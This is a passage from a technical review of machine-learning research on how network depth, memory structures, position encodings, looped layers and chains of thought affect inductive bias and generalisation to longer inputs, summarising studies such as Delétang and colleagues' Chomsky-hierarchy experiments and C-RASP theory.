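The two-layer network fills in 1 and the four-layer network fills in 4, the values that minimise their respective weight-decay penalties. With many layers, each direction with nonzero stretch adds about the same amount to the penalty, however large the stretch, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of such directions. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) uses this to explain why deep networks trained with weight decay tend towards low-rank solutions.

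*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the preference for low rank exists even without weight decay, because a larger share of weight settings gives low rank in a deep network than in a shallow one. Its measure is effective rank, which depends on how evenly a network stretches different directions and so does not jump when a tiny stretch reaches zero. If every layer stretches one direction twice as much as another, the ratio between them is 4 after two layers and 16 after four, and the effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.25.

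Random layers don't align so neatly, but when Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random networks at each of several depths, the deeper ones still tended to have internal features of lower effective rank. The difference remained after training, and it appeared even with training methods that don't use gradients, including one that kept the best of 100,000 random networks. This agrees with the evidence that the bias comes largely from how weights map to functions.

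They then used the effect to improve a six-layer image classifier. They replaced each layer's weight matrix with a product of several matrices, which can be multiplied back into a single matrix after training. All the networks in this table can therefore compute the same functions. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories.

| Expansion of each layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
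|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 times | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 times | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 times | 88.0% | 61.5% |

Huh and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, so every figure is somewhat too high, but the extra matrices clearly helped without adding computational power. A shorter program is therefore only one possible reason when a deep network beats a shallow one.

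The benefit was smaller for networks that were already deep. On ImageNet, doubling the matrices raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in a network with 8 layers, 0.9 points with 10 and 0.4 points with 18, but brought no improvement with 34 or more. The preference can also be harmful. When Huh and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks on linear functions of high rank, the networks failed to fit even the training data, although shallow ones fitted it perfectly. Huh and colleagues could not rule out that a better training method would have succeeded.

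Theorists have found related preferences in other kinds of network. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends rank to non-linear functions, and suggests that a network of the right depth learns a function with about the same rank as the true one. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) finds that the preference of linear residual networks lies between minimising the sum of the stretches, as the two-layer network does, and minimising the rank. Transformers are also residual networks, so the table with the missing number may exaggerate how strongly depth affects them.

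### Image classifiers that became too deep

Adding more ordinary layers can also stop improving generalisation. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained residual image classifiers with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. At widths of 16, 32 and 64, every network labelled all its training images correctly, but test error first fell and then rose as depth increased.

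This comparison holds training error fixed but not the number of weights, which grew with depth. Widening the networks also added weights but lowered the test error, so the number of weights alone cannot explain why test error rose with depth. A failure to fit the training data cannot explain it either, though training may have led the deeper networks to worse solutions among those that fit. In networks with a width of only 8, test loss fell as depth increased and then levelled off, but these networks had not reached zero training loss even at large depths. Nichani and colleagues suggest that other researchers' image classifiers kept improving with depth because they had not fitted their training data perfectly either.

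To explain the curve, Nichani and colleagues studied linear convolutional networks of infinite width, for which they could calculate the effect of depth exactly. Training such a network amounts to comparing images through a fixed set of pixel patterns, some of which count more than others. In a network that averages its final layer, the most important pattern at low depth covers much of the image, so the network mostly compares overall brightness. At very high depth, that pattern shrinks to a single pixel, and the network ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together. At some depth in between, the pattern combines nearby pixels on a useful scale. When the researchers used this method to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the test loss was lowest near the depth at which the network's patterns best matched the correct answer.

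In this account, the best depth depends on the images, not on how many steps of computation the task needs, because extra layers don't make a linear network more computationally powerful. The effect is separate from the one in tanh networks, where extra layers can push a network towards chaos and weaken its bias towards simple functions.

Huh and colleagues' experiments from the following year also found a best depth, with expressivity held fixed. But both studies trained image classifiers with repeated passes over small collections of photographs. For a language model trained on a single pass over far more data, the best depth may depend more on how well the model can fit the text.

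### Transformers and new combinations of words

Petty and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes on about 131 billion tokens of web text. Within each size, the deeper models had narrower feed-forward layers, which kept the total number of parameters about the same. They measured perplexity. A model with a perplexity of k predicts the next token about as well as a uniform guess among k tokens, and doubling the perplexity adds one bit to the average loss per token.

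| Weights | Best depth | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 layers | 1.59 times | 0.67 |
| 134 million | 12 layers | 1.86 times | 0.90 |
| 374 million | 24 layers | 1.99 times | 0.99 |

Larger models could make use of more layers, but at every size the first few layers brought most of the improvement. Perplexity began to rise again once the feed-forward part became narrower than the model's internal representation of each word, which would happen beyond 12 layers in the example with 18.9 million weights.

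They then trained the models further on tasks whose test examples combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS, where models translate English sentences into a formal notation, a word such as "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Deeper models generally did better on these out-of-distribution tests, but on COGS the benefit levelled off after four to six layers. It levelled off after two to four layers on a version of COGS with simpler notation and on GeoQuery, which involves turning questions about American geography into database queries. These limits were about the same for all three model sizes. On a fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the results varied too much to show a clear limit.

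Deeper models might have done better only because they were better language models to begin with. To check this, Petty and colleagues stopped pretraining each deeper model when it reached a shallow model's final perplexity. After further training on COGS, the deeper models still did better, up to six layers. They also did better when the researchers compared models at points where their loss on in-distribution examples was equal. These checks used single runs, but they are the most direct evidence that depth improves a language model's inductive bias, because the models compared had the same number of weights and fit the data equally well.

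The improvement was mostly limited to familiar words in unfamiliar positions. Even the deepest of the largest models failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. A short program for English grammar would apply the same rule at every level of nesting, so it should handle both kinds of test. The deep models seem to have learned something more useful than the shallow ones did, but not that rule.

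### The best shape for a language model

More recent studies disagree about how deep language models should be. *Index SLM Technical Report* compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one. Both have 1.01 billion weights, not counting the vocabulary, and need the same amount of computation. The deeper model was consistently better, but a comparison of only two depths cannot show where the benefit of adding layers ends.

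Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, cover many more shapes, though in much smaller models. They trained 152 configurations with between 300,000 and 50 million weights. The best depth rose from 6 layers in the smallest models to 20 layers at 10 million weights and 40 at 50 million. Their fitted formula is

best depth ≈ 5.3 × (millions of weights)^0.46.

According to the formula, the best network with four times as many weights is about 1.9 times as deep and 1.5 times as wide. Sun and colleagues compared networks with the same number of weights but not the same amount of computation, and they did not adjust the training method for each depth. They do not offer the formula as a rule for large models.

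Fahim and Karim reach the opposite conclusion. They recommend increasing width much faster than depth, with depth growing as the 0.12 power of training computation and width as the 0.34 power. In their largest comparison, between models of about 7 billion weights, a 64-layer model ended with a loss of 2.417 and a 32-layer model with 2.298, so the deeper model's perplexity was about 13% higher.

This evidence is weak. Fahim and Karim trained each model once and used the same peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for every shape. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, raising the peak learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave a model with a billion weights a clear and lasting advantage. If deep and wide models train best at different rates, using one rate for both gives an advantage to the shape it suits better. Fahim and Karim also report the size of the 64-layer model as 6.38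 billion weights in one place and 7.08 billion in another. In smaller models of width 512, the loss rose from 3.435 with 16 layers to 3.468 with 24, then fell to 3.441 with 32.

They too attribute this result to training. They measured gradients that became exponentially weaker towards the first layers, and argue that those layers therefore learn little. If so, their deep models did not use their computational power, and a better training method might change the result. Sun and colleagues cite 2025 work on one such method, CompleteP, which adjusts a network's scale and training to its depth and can make deep models more efficient.

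*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) compares two ways of enlarging a 12-layer model of width 768. Adding six layers lowered the validation loss more per added weight than widening the model to 1,152. However, widening added about two and a half times as many weights, and each further weight usually helps less than the one before, so this measure favoured the smaller addition. The paper warns against concluding that depth is generally better.

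Depth had a much larger advantage in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which studies transformers that plan routes. The paper measures error by how much worse a route is than the best one. Doubling the number of weights by adding layers roughly halved this gap, while doubling it by adding width reduced the gap by only 15% to 24%. The best balance between depth and width may therefore depend on the task, as Bengio suggested in 2009, and a result from language modelling may not hold for other tasks.

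Overall, in comparisons at a fixed number of weights, networks with more than a handful of layers do better, and the best number of layers seems to grow with the size of the model. But the loss measurements mostly show that deeper models fit text better. Among the language-model studies, only the checks by Petty and colleagues distinguish a better fit from better generalisation at equal fit.

### Whether models use their extra layers

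If deeper models do better because they run longer programs, their extra layers should build on one another's results. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for signs of this in existing models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Layers in the second half of the network contributed much less to this total than those in the first half.

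Csordás and colleagues also skipped individual layers. Skipping a late layer while the model processed earlier words had little effect on what it later computed for new words, but late layers still mattered for the word the model was currently predicting. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities of the next word and does not produce intermediate results for later use.

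A program that solves problems in steps should need more steps for harder ones. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested models on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and on questions that required combining more and more facts, with 20 examples at each level. They found that harder problems did not shift the computation towards later layers. They also predicted the internal state of a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen 2.5 14B, from that of the 1.5-billion-weight version, using a separate linear map for each pair of layers. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the middle of the small model corresponded to the middle of the large one. They infer that the larger model does much the same computation in smaller steps. This is plausible, but a linear map can match what the two models share and miss anything else the larger one does.

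Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. One of their measures finds the point at which layers stop erasing information from the running total and start strengthening what is already there. Another finds the first layer at which the model's five most likely next words begin to overlap substantially with its final five. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the two measures gave these results:

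| Model size (weights) | Layers | Layers before strengthening begins | Layers before the top words overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 16 | 24 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 27 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 43 | 61 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share of layers in use stays roughly constant as models grow. But the number of layers in use rises from 16 to 43 on the first measure, so larger models appear to use more sequential steps. The measures also give different estimates of how much depth is wasted. In the largest model, about a third of the layers come after the turning point on one measure, but only three do on the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and sometimes unstable.

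They found no consistent increase in effective depth on harder problems, or in models that had learned to write out long chains of thought. Those models reason better than the versions they were trained from, but apparently not by doing deeper computation for each word.

These patterns may come from the training data more than from the transformer design. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when they were not also trained to predict the question, which is mostly unpredictable. Pretrained models have to predict all kinds of text, so the best use of many of their layers may be to refine the probabilities of the next word.

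Csordás and colleagues also cite Petty and colleagues as finding that depth does not help models handle new combinations. This overstates the result, since the first few layers helped even at equal perplexity. But both studies are evidence against the idea that current language models use each extra layer to carry out another step of a general procedure.

### More complex neurons or more of them

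Making each unit more complex can also increase a network's computational power. Sutskever has suggested that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tests artificial neurons that do more computation than standard ones. Each has several memory units that fade at different speeds, and a small network that updates them.

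Spieler and colleagues found that performance improved when they added neurons and when they made each neuron more complex. With a fixed number of weights, however, making neurons more complex means having fewer of them, and the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. On a task of predicting the next character in Wikipedia text, the best network they tried had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many weights, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each. They also found a best balance between the number of neurons and their complexity when they fixed the amount of computation or the running time instead.

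They explain the trade-off by treating each neuron as a noisy channel. A more complex neuron gives a clearer signal, while each additional neuron partly repeats what the others already carry. In their model, *N* neurons with a signal-to-noise ratio of *s* carry

½ × the sum of log₂(1 + *s*/*i*^β) for *i* from 1 to *N*

bits of useful information, where a larger *β* means more repetition. For illustration, let *β* be 1, let the signal-to-noise ratio be the square of the number of weights in each neuron, and ignore the weights that connect neurons. With 64 weights in total, 64 neurons of one weight each carry 3.0 bits, and a single neuron with all 64 weights carries 6.0. Eight neurons of eight weights each carry 16.7 bits.

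The study supports the idea that more powerful neurons can reduce the number of weights a network needs, but only up to a point that depends on the total number available. It compared test performance without matching the networks on how well they fitted their training data, so it does not show that complex neurons have a better inductive bias. All the main results are for one kind of neuron. Spieler and colleagues also warn that a fixed training method may have suited some combinations better than others.

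## Testing on inputs longer than those seen in training

Testing on longer inputs can reveal differences between networks that do equally well on in-distribution tests. For example, a network that computes parity with a loop and one that has learned a separate rule for each length up to 40 bits are both always right on strings of up to 40 bits, but only the first has a rule for longer strings.

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) compare two ways to reverse a string. One learner stores each symbol under a label for its position, so a string longer than any in training requires labels it has never used. The other moves a counter up one step for each symbol it reads and down one step for each symbol it writes. Before writing, it looks up what it read when the counter last had the same value. Its choices depend on what it finds there, not on the counter's value.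 With two possible symbols, only eight situations are possible, and all of them occur in strings of length two.

He and Wu prove that if a learner's answers depend on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as a position, then some other learner gives the same answers at every training length but a different answer on a longer input. Training data can't distinguish the two, so the choice between them depends entirely on inductive bias.

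### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

A procedure that works at every length may also need memory that grows with the input. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, sorts sets of strings by the kind of grammar that generates them. Each level corresponds to a kind of machine, and these machines differ in their memory.

At the lowest level, called regular, the machine has only a fixed number of states. Parity needs just two, even and odd. At the next level, called context-free, the machine also has a stack, from which it can reach only the top item. It can reverse a string by pushing each symbol onto the stack and then taking them off. A machine with only a fixed number of states can't reverse long strings because it has nowhere to store them.

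Writing a string out twice in its original order is harder, because a stack returns the last symbol first. This task belongs to the context-sensitive level, where the machine can read or rewrite any part of a tape about as long as the input. At the top level is the Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape.

### Fifteen tasks

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether these levels predict length generalisation. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using random strings of 1 to 40 symbols drawn fresh throughout training, and then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols.

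Delétang and colleagues gave a plain recurrent network either a stack or a tape, which it learned by gradient descent to operate. They also tested transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with an extra memory cell that can act as a set of counters. A model's score is the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. They reported the best score from ten random starts and several training settings, and counted 90% or more as success. The best score shows whether a kind of model can learn the procedure at all, but not how reliably it does so.

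| Task | Memory needed | Plain recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first and last symbols match? | Fixed state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | Fixed state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Parity | Fixed state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Position after moves on a five-place circle | Fixed state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
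| Carry out stack operations | Stack | 56 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 58 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | Stack | 41 | 96 | 95 | 59 | 33 |
| Solve an equation modulo 5 | Stack | 51 | 56 | 64 | 68 | 26 |
| Write a string twice | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Find the missing symbol in a doubled string | Tape | 52 | 55 | 100 | 54 | 56 |
| Write odd positions, then even ones | Tape | 51 | 52 | 100 | 56 | 53 |
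| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 56 | 54 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
| Take a binary square root | Tape | 54 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 52 |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | Tape | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

Guessing scores 20% on some tasks and 50% on others. The plain recurrent network solved exactly the four tasks that need only a fixed state. A stack raised the total to seven and a tape to eleven. Delétang and colleagues say that they trained every design long enough to be near-optimal on the training lengths for every task, so a poor fit to the training data shouldn't explain the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that a more powerful model can generalise better. They also found that the network with a stack reversed strings by pushing symbols until the input ended and then taking them off one by one, which is the general procedure.

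The level predicted performance less reliably on other tasks. Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, which is more than these networks can carry out, so the tape did not help enough. The LSTM sorted almost perfectly, because sorting five kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind. The network with a tape scored only 71% on sorting.

Transformers did not fit the hierarchy. They failed three of the four easiest tasks but succeeded at sorting, which is nominally among the hardest. Sorting suits them because the order of the input doesn't affect the result.

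### Tests of the result

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas most of Delétang and colleagues' tasks turn one string into another. They therefore trained networks to classify strings as inside or outside a language, using 18 languages that included versions of the original tasks. Many of the strings outside a language were only a few edits away from one inside it.

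Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs again usually beat transformers on longer strings. Every language that any of the three recognised perfectly was regular, except Majority, which asks whether a string has more ones than zeros. One of the original results reversed, on the task of deciding whether the first and last symbols match. Transformers averaged 99% on it, LSTMs 83% and plain recurrent networks 60%. When Butoi and colleagues used somewhat longer strings to guide training and picked the best of 40 runs, the plain recurrent network also reached 100%. This shows that it could represent the rule, so its low average reflects what training tends to find. Butoi and colleagues did not test networks with a stack or tape, so the main evidence that extra memory helps still comes from the original study.

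He and Wu repeated the original 15 tasks in 2026. To separate failures to generalise from failures to fit, they considered only runs that were at least 99% correct on new strings of 31 to 40 symbols. Of 19 such LSTM runs, 12, all on fixed-state tasks, stayed at least 99% correct on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. None of the 19 such transformer runs did.

### Short programs in a transformer's own language

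Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, offer a different explanation of when transformers succeed. They use RASP-L, a variant of the programming language RASP, which was designed to match what a transformer computes. Each line of a RASP-L program takes at most one transformer layer. Programs can't use loops, and they can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic on positions.

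Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a fully trained transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. The conjecture rests on a simple model in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This model applies the minimum description length principle to programs in a language chosen to suit the network. Parity has a short program in a language with loops, but Zhou and colleagues could not write a simple one in RASP-L.

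Their results were consistent with the conjecture. Transformers generalised well on four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string of distinct symbols. After training on counts of up to 60 numbers, they were nearly perfect on counts of 150. They did no better than chance at addition and parity when inputs were only five symbols longer than those in training. The variety of training lengths also mattered, since transformers trained on counts of a single length did not generalise.

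Copying shows how a small change to a task can alter the shortest program that solves it. If the string is *cadb* and the network has just written *a*, it can find the *a* in the original and copy the symbol after it, *d*. This look-up works for strings of any length if no symbol repeats.

If the string is *abaabb* and the network has written *aba*, looking up the last symbol does not determine what comes next, because the three *a*s in the original are followed by *b*, *a* and *b*. Looking up the last two symbols, *ba*, gives the right answer here, but longer strings repeat longer stretches. With two kinds of symbol there are only 32 possible stretches of five, so every string of 37 or more symbols repeats at least one. A rule that works for all lengths has to find the matching position in the original, which requires the arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. Transformers trained on strings of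 up to 40 distinct symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but those trained on strings with only two kinds of symbol failed to generalise to longer strings.

The network with a tape wrote each bit string twice without difficulty, so the task is not hard for every model. It is hard for transformers because of the operations they can perform.

### From conjecture to theorem

RASP-L was never fully formalised, so nobody could prove that a task lacks a short program in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise language called C-RASP, whose main operation counts the earlier positions that meet a condition. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether parentheses match by counting the opening and closing ones. The closing count must never exceed the opening count, and the two must be equal at the end.

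Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner selects a transformer that is correct on every input up to length *n*/2 and almost minimises a penalty on layers, numerical precision and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once *n* is large enough, the selected transformer is correct on every input up to length *n*. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many procedures to consider, and each wrong one fails on some input, so a large enough *n* rules them all out.

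They also prove that no transformer covered by their theory can copy arbitrary strings of every length. Such a transformer can carry only about *C* log₂ *N* bits from the first *N* symbols to the rest of the input, where *C* is fixed for that transformer. When the string grows from 1,000 random bits to 2,000, the limit rises by *C* bits, but copying requires another 1,000.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings only for the 13 languages with programs. One task they failed was deciding whether the last symbol other than *e* is *b*, which a recurrent network can do by remembering a single bit.

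The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with two layers. They construct programs that accept some string only if a given equation has a solution in whole numbers. Distinguishing such a program from one that rejects everything therefore requires knowing whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can decide for every equation.

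A bound does exist for transformers with fixed numerical precision, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all inputs up to a certain length also agree on all longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a successor language, C\*-RASP, with a guarantee similar to Huang and colleagues'. All these theorems assume ideal learning, not gradient descent on a sample.

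Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories. They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32, tested them on sizes up to 256, and counted a task as solved if any trained model succeeded across the whole range. C-RASP matched 13 of the 16 outcomes, the most of any theory, but this is only moderately impressive because predicting failure every time would have matched 10. A theory that transformers can do everything that fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can do matched only 8, mostly because it predicted successes that did not happen. So what a transformer could represent in principle was a poor guide to length generalisation.

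C-RASP also makes some correct predictions, possibly for the wrong reason. It predicts that transformers will fail on parity because no C-RASP program computes it, but Altabaa and colleagues' transformers could not learn even short cases. Trained on 65,536 eight-bit examples, they reached between 50% and 59% accuracy on the training data. This suggests that gradient descent failed before any limits on generalising to longer inputs became relevant.

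### Position encodings and data format

Attention uses only limited information about the order of symbols unless the designer adds position encodings, which are numbers that represent each symbol's position. Absolute encodings add a different list of numbers at each position, so a network trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols has never used the list for the forty-first. Rotary encodings instead rotate a symbol's internal representation by an angle proportional to its position. Comparisons between symbols then depend on how far apart they are, but longer inputs still include distances that did not occur in training.

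Delétang and colleagues tested the transformer with four positional encodings and with none, and the table gives the best result for each task. They suspected that unfamiliar positions caused the failures. On string reversal, the transformer's first layer produced similar numbers for inputs of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different ones for 150.

Later work has not found a position encoding that is best for every task. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that, on a task of selecting a position, models with rotary encodings applied the rule at new lengths, while those with absolute encodings did so only within the training range. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) describes rotary encodings as poor at length generalisation and cites earlier work that favoured no encoding. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine options, including no encoding.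 Relative encodings worked for looking up what followed an earlier copy of a symbol. For parentheses nested to any depth, only a model without encodings succeeded, in one of five runs.

A designer can also reduce the problem of unfamiliar positions without changing the rest of the network. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) used random fractional position values during training, so that the network was already trained on a wide range of values before it was given longer inputs. This improved length generalisation with several existing encodings.

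The format of the data can matter just as much. Zhou and colleagues labelled digits with the same place value with the same letter, so the network could match them without calculating positions. For example, 54 + 37 became *a*5*b*4 + *a*3*b*7. They also had the network write the answer backwards, as *b*1*a*9. Adding from the right is easier because each carry depends only on the previous pair of digits and their answer digit. On 50-digit sums where a carry runs through the whole number, most transformers trained on more than 40 digits got perfect scores with reversed answers. With answers in the usual order, they did not generalise until the researchers included more long carries in the training data.

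In a 2021 study that Yang and colleagues cite, size alone did not solve the problem. Models with 50 million to 3 billion weights all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers, however, led to some success on 60-digit numbers.

### Newer kinds of memory

Some recent designs restore the running memory that transformers lack. *Mamba-3* (2026) describes a recurrent model that solves parity by rotating its internal state by an angle that depends on the input. Rotating the state half a turn for each one and leaving it unchanged for each zero is enough to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even, at any input length. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) compares several fast alternatives to transformers on parity and counting. The only one that generalised on both tasks was a version of the LSTM that combined layers suited to counting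 with layers that update a running state. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better generalisation to longer inputs when a transformer repeats the same layers more times on those inputs.

He and Wu built a memory that works on the same principle as their second string-reverser. A small recurrent network, the only part that is trained, moves three counters that each return to zero after 2,310 steps, and looks up what it recorded when a counter last showed a matching value. The system solved nine of the 15 tasks, including five that none of their LSTMs or transformers solved, such as reversing a string and adding binary numbers. He and Wu trained it on strings of at most five symbols and then substituted larger counters, after which it reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

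The same design still learned wrong rules when the training inputs were too short. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, it learned a rule that matched addition on those sums but not on longer ones. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, it added at least 99% of pairs of 100-bit numbers correctly.

In another experiment, He and Wu gave the small network the number of the current step as an extra input, which let it represent new rules as well as all the old ones. On string reversal, the trained network barely used the step number and was still completely accurate at length 500. On arithmetic modulo 5, which doesn't require memory that grows with the input, accuracy at that length fell to between 29% and 67%. He and Wu could detect this problem on short strings. When they changed only the step number, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, although the correct answer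 never depends on it.

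## Adding steps by repeating layers or writing out reasoning

Looped transformers and chains of thought both add sequential steps without adding weights. This makes the effect of computational power easier to isolate than in ordinary networks, where adding layers also adds weights. For example, running four standard layers of width 768 six times gives the same depth as 24 different layers, but with about 28 million weights instead of about 170 million. A chain of thought adds steps because a language model runs all its layers again for every word it writes.

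### One pass through a looped transformer

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to answer questions by chaining facts. One of their illustrations is the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which in their format is three symbols: *Imagine*, *performer* and *spouse*.

The transformer first turns each symbol into a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then uses attention and its feed-forward part to update a running total at each symbol's position. After the fourth and last layer, an ordinary transformer would turn the running total at *spouse* into a probability for every possible answer. A looped transformer instead feeds the running totals for all three positions back into the first layer, and produces the probabilities only after the last loop.

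In the first of two loops, a trained model can find that John Lennon performed the song and store this at the *performer* position. In the second, it can find Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono, at the *spouse* position. Both loops use the same weights, so they use the same stored facts.

The intermediate answer stays in the running totals. In a chain of thought, the model would write "John Lennon" and read it back as input. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) describe a chain of thought as a loop that produces one word per pass, and prove that a looped transformer can reproduce *T* steps of it in *T* loops.

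### What a logarithmic number of loops adds

An ordinary transformer takes the same number of sequential steps however long its input is. Theorists compare it with a threshold circuit of fixed depth, whose gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1. They believe, but have not proved, that such circuits would have to be impractically large to solve some simple sequential problems at every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. These transformers can compute only what fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can, so by Håstad's theorem they cannot compute parity at every length.

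Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, let the number of loops grow with the logarithm of the input's length. To see why this helps, suppose each input symbol describes a way of shuffling five cups, and the task is to find their final order. Applying 1,024 shuffles one at a time takes 1,024 steps. But two neighbouring shuffles combine into one, so one round of combining leaves 512 shuffles, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Every round repeats the same operation, which suits a loop. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer with fixed weights can recognise any regular language with logarithmically many loops, using a block of eight layers that repeats, followed by nine final layers.

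The same idea can test whether a path connects two points in a network. A path of up to eight steps leads from A to B if some point C lies within four steps of A and B lies within four steps of C. For a network of 128 points, seven rounds are enough, and the computation takes 32 layers. But it also needs a blank symbol as working space for every possible triple of points, about two million in total.

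These theorems also show that a fixed number of layers can be enough for long inputs in practice. With separate weights for each round, recognising a regular language takes 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers for inputs of length *n*, so 32 layers are enough for any string of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers for up to 262,144.

To check whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on a version of the shuffling task, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They recorded the longest length at which the best run was at least 95% accurate. Adding about 4.8 layers doubled that length, whereas doubling the network's width added only about seven shuffles. By their fitted line, 6 layers can handle about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. On this task, unlike parity on a hidden subset, what a network could represent was a good guide to what it learned.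 The experiment does not measure length generalisation, because the test sequences were no longer than those in training.

### What a chain of thought adds

A logarithmic number of written steps adds much less than a logarithmic number of loops. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with that many written steps stays within the limits of fixed-depth threshold circuits. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had found that chains this short add little, while chains as long as the input add real power on sequential problems.

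Li and colleagues prove that with *T* steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. Roughly, the model computes one gate at a time and looks up the earlier results it needs. The model's width must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough to recognise any regular language.

In their experiments, transformers trained to write intermediate steps solved three tasks that theorists believe are inherently sequential, even when they had few layers. Transformers trained to answer directly needed many layers or failed. As in Kim and Suzuki's work on parity, the training examples included the steps.

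Long chains of thought can also solve problems that a logarithmic number of loops probably cannot. One such problem is computing a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its inputs. A chain of thought can do this one gate at a time, but unless P equals NC, no transformer whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length can do it for every circuit.

Earlier proofs that a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine required a larger model for longer inputs. Li and Wang (2025) remove this requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They treat the context window, the recent text that the model can read, as a queue. At each step the model reads the oldest symbol in the window and writes a new one at the end, so the contents of the Turing machine's tape circulate through the window.

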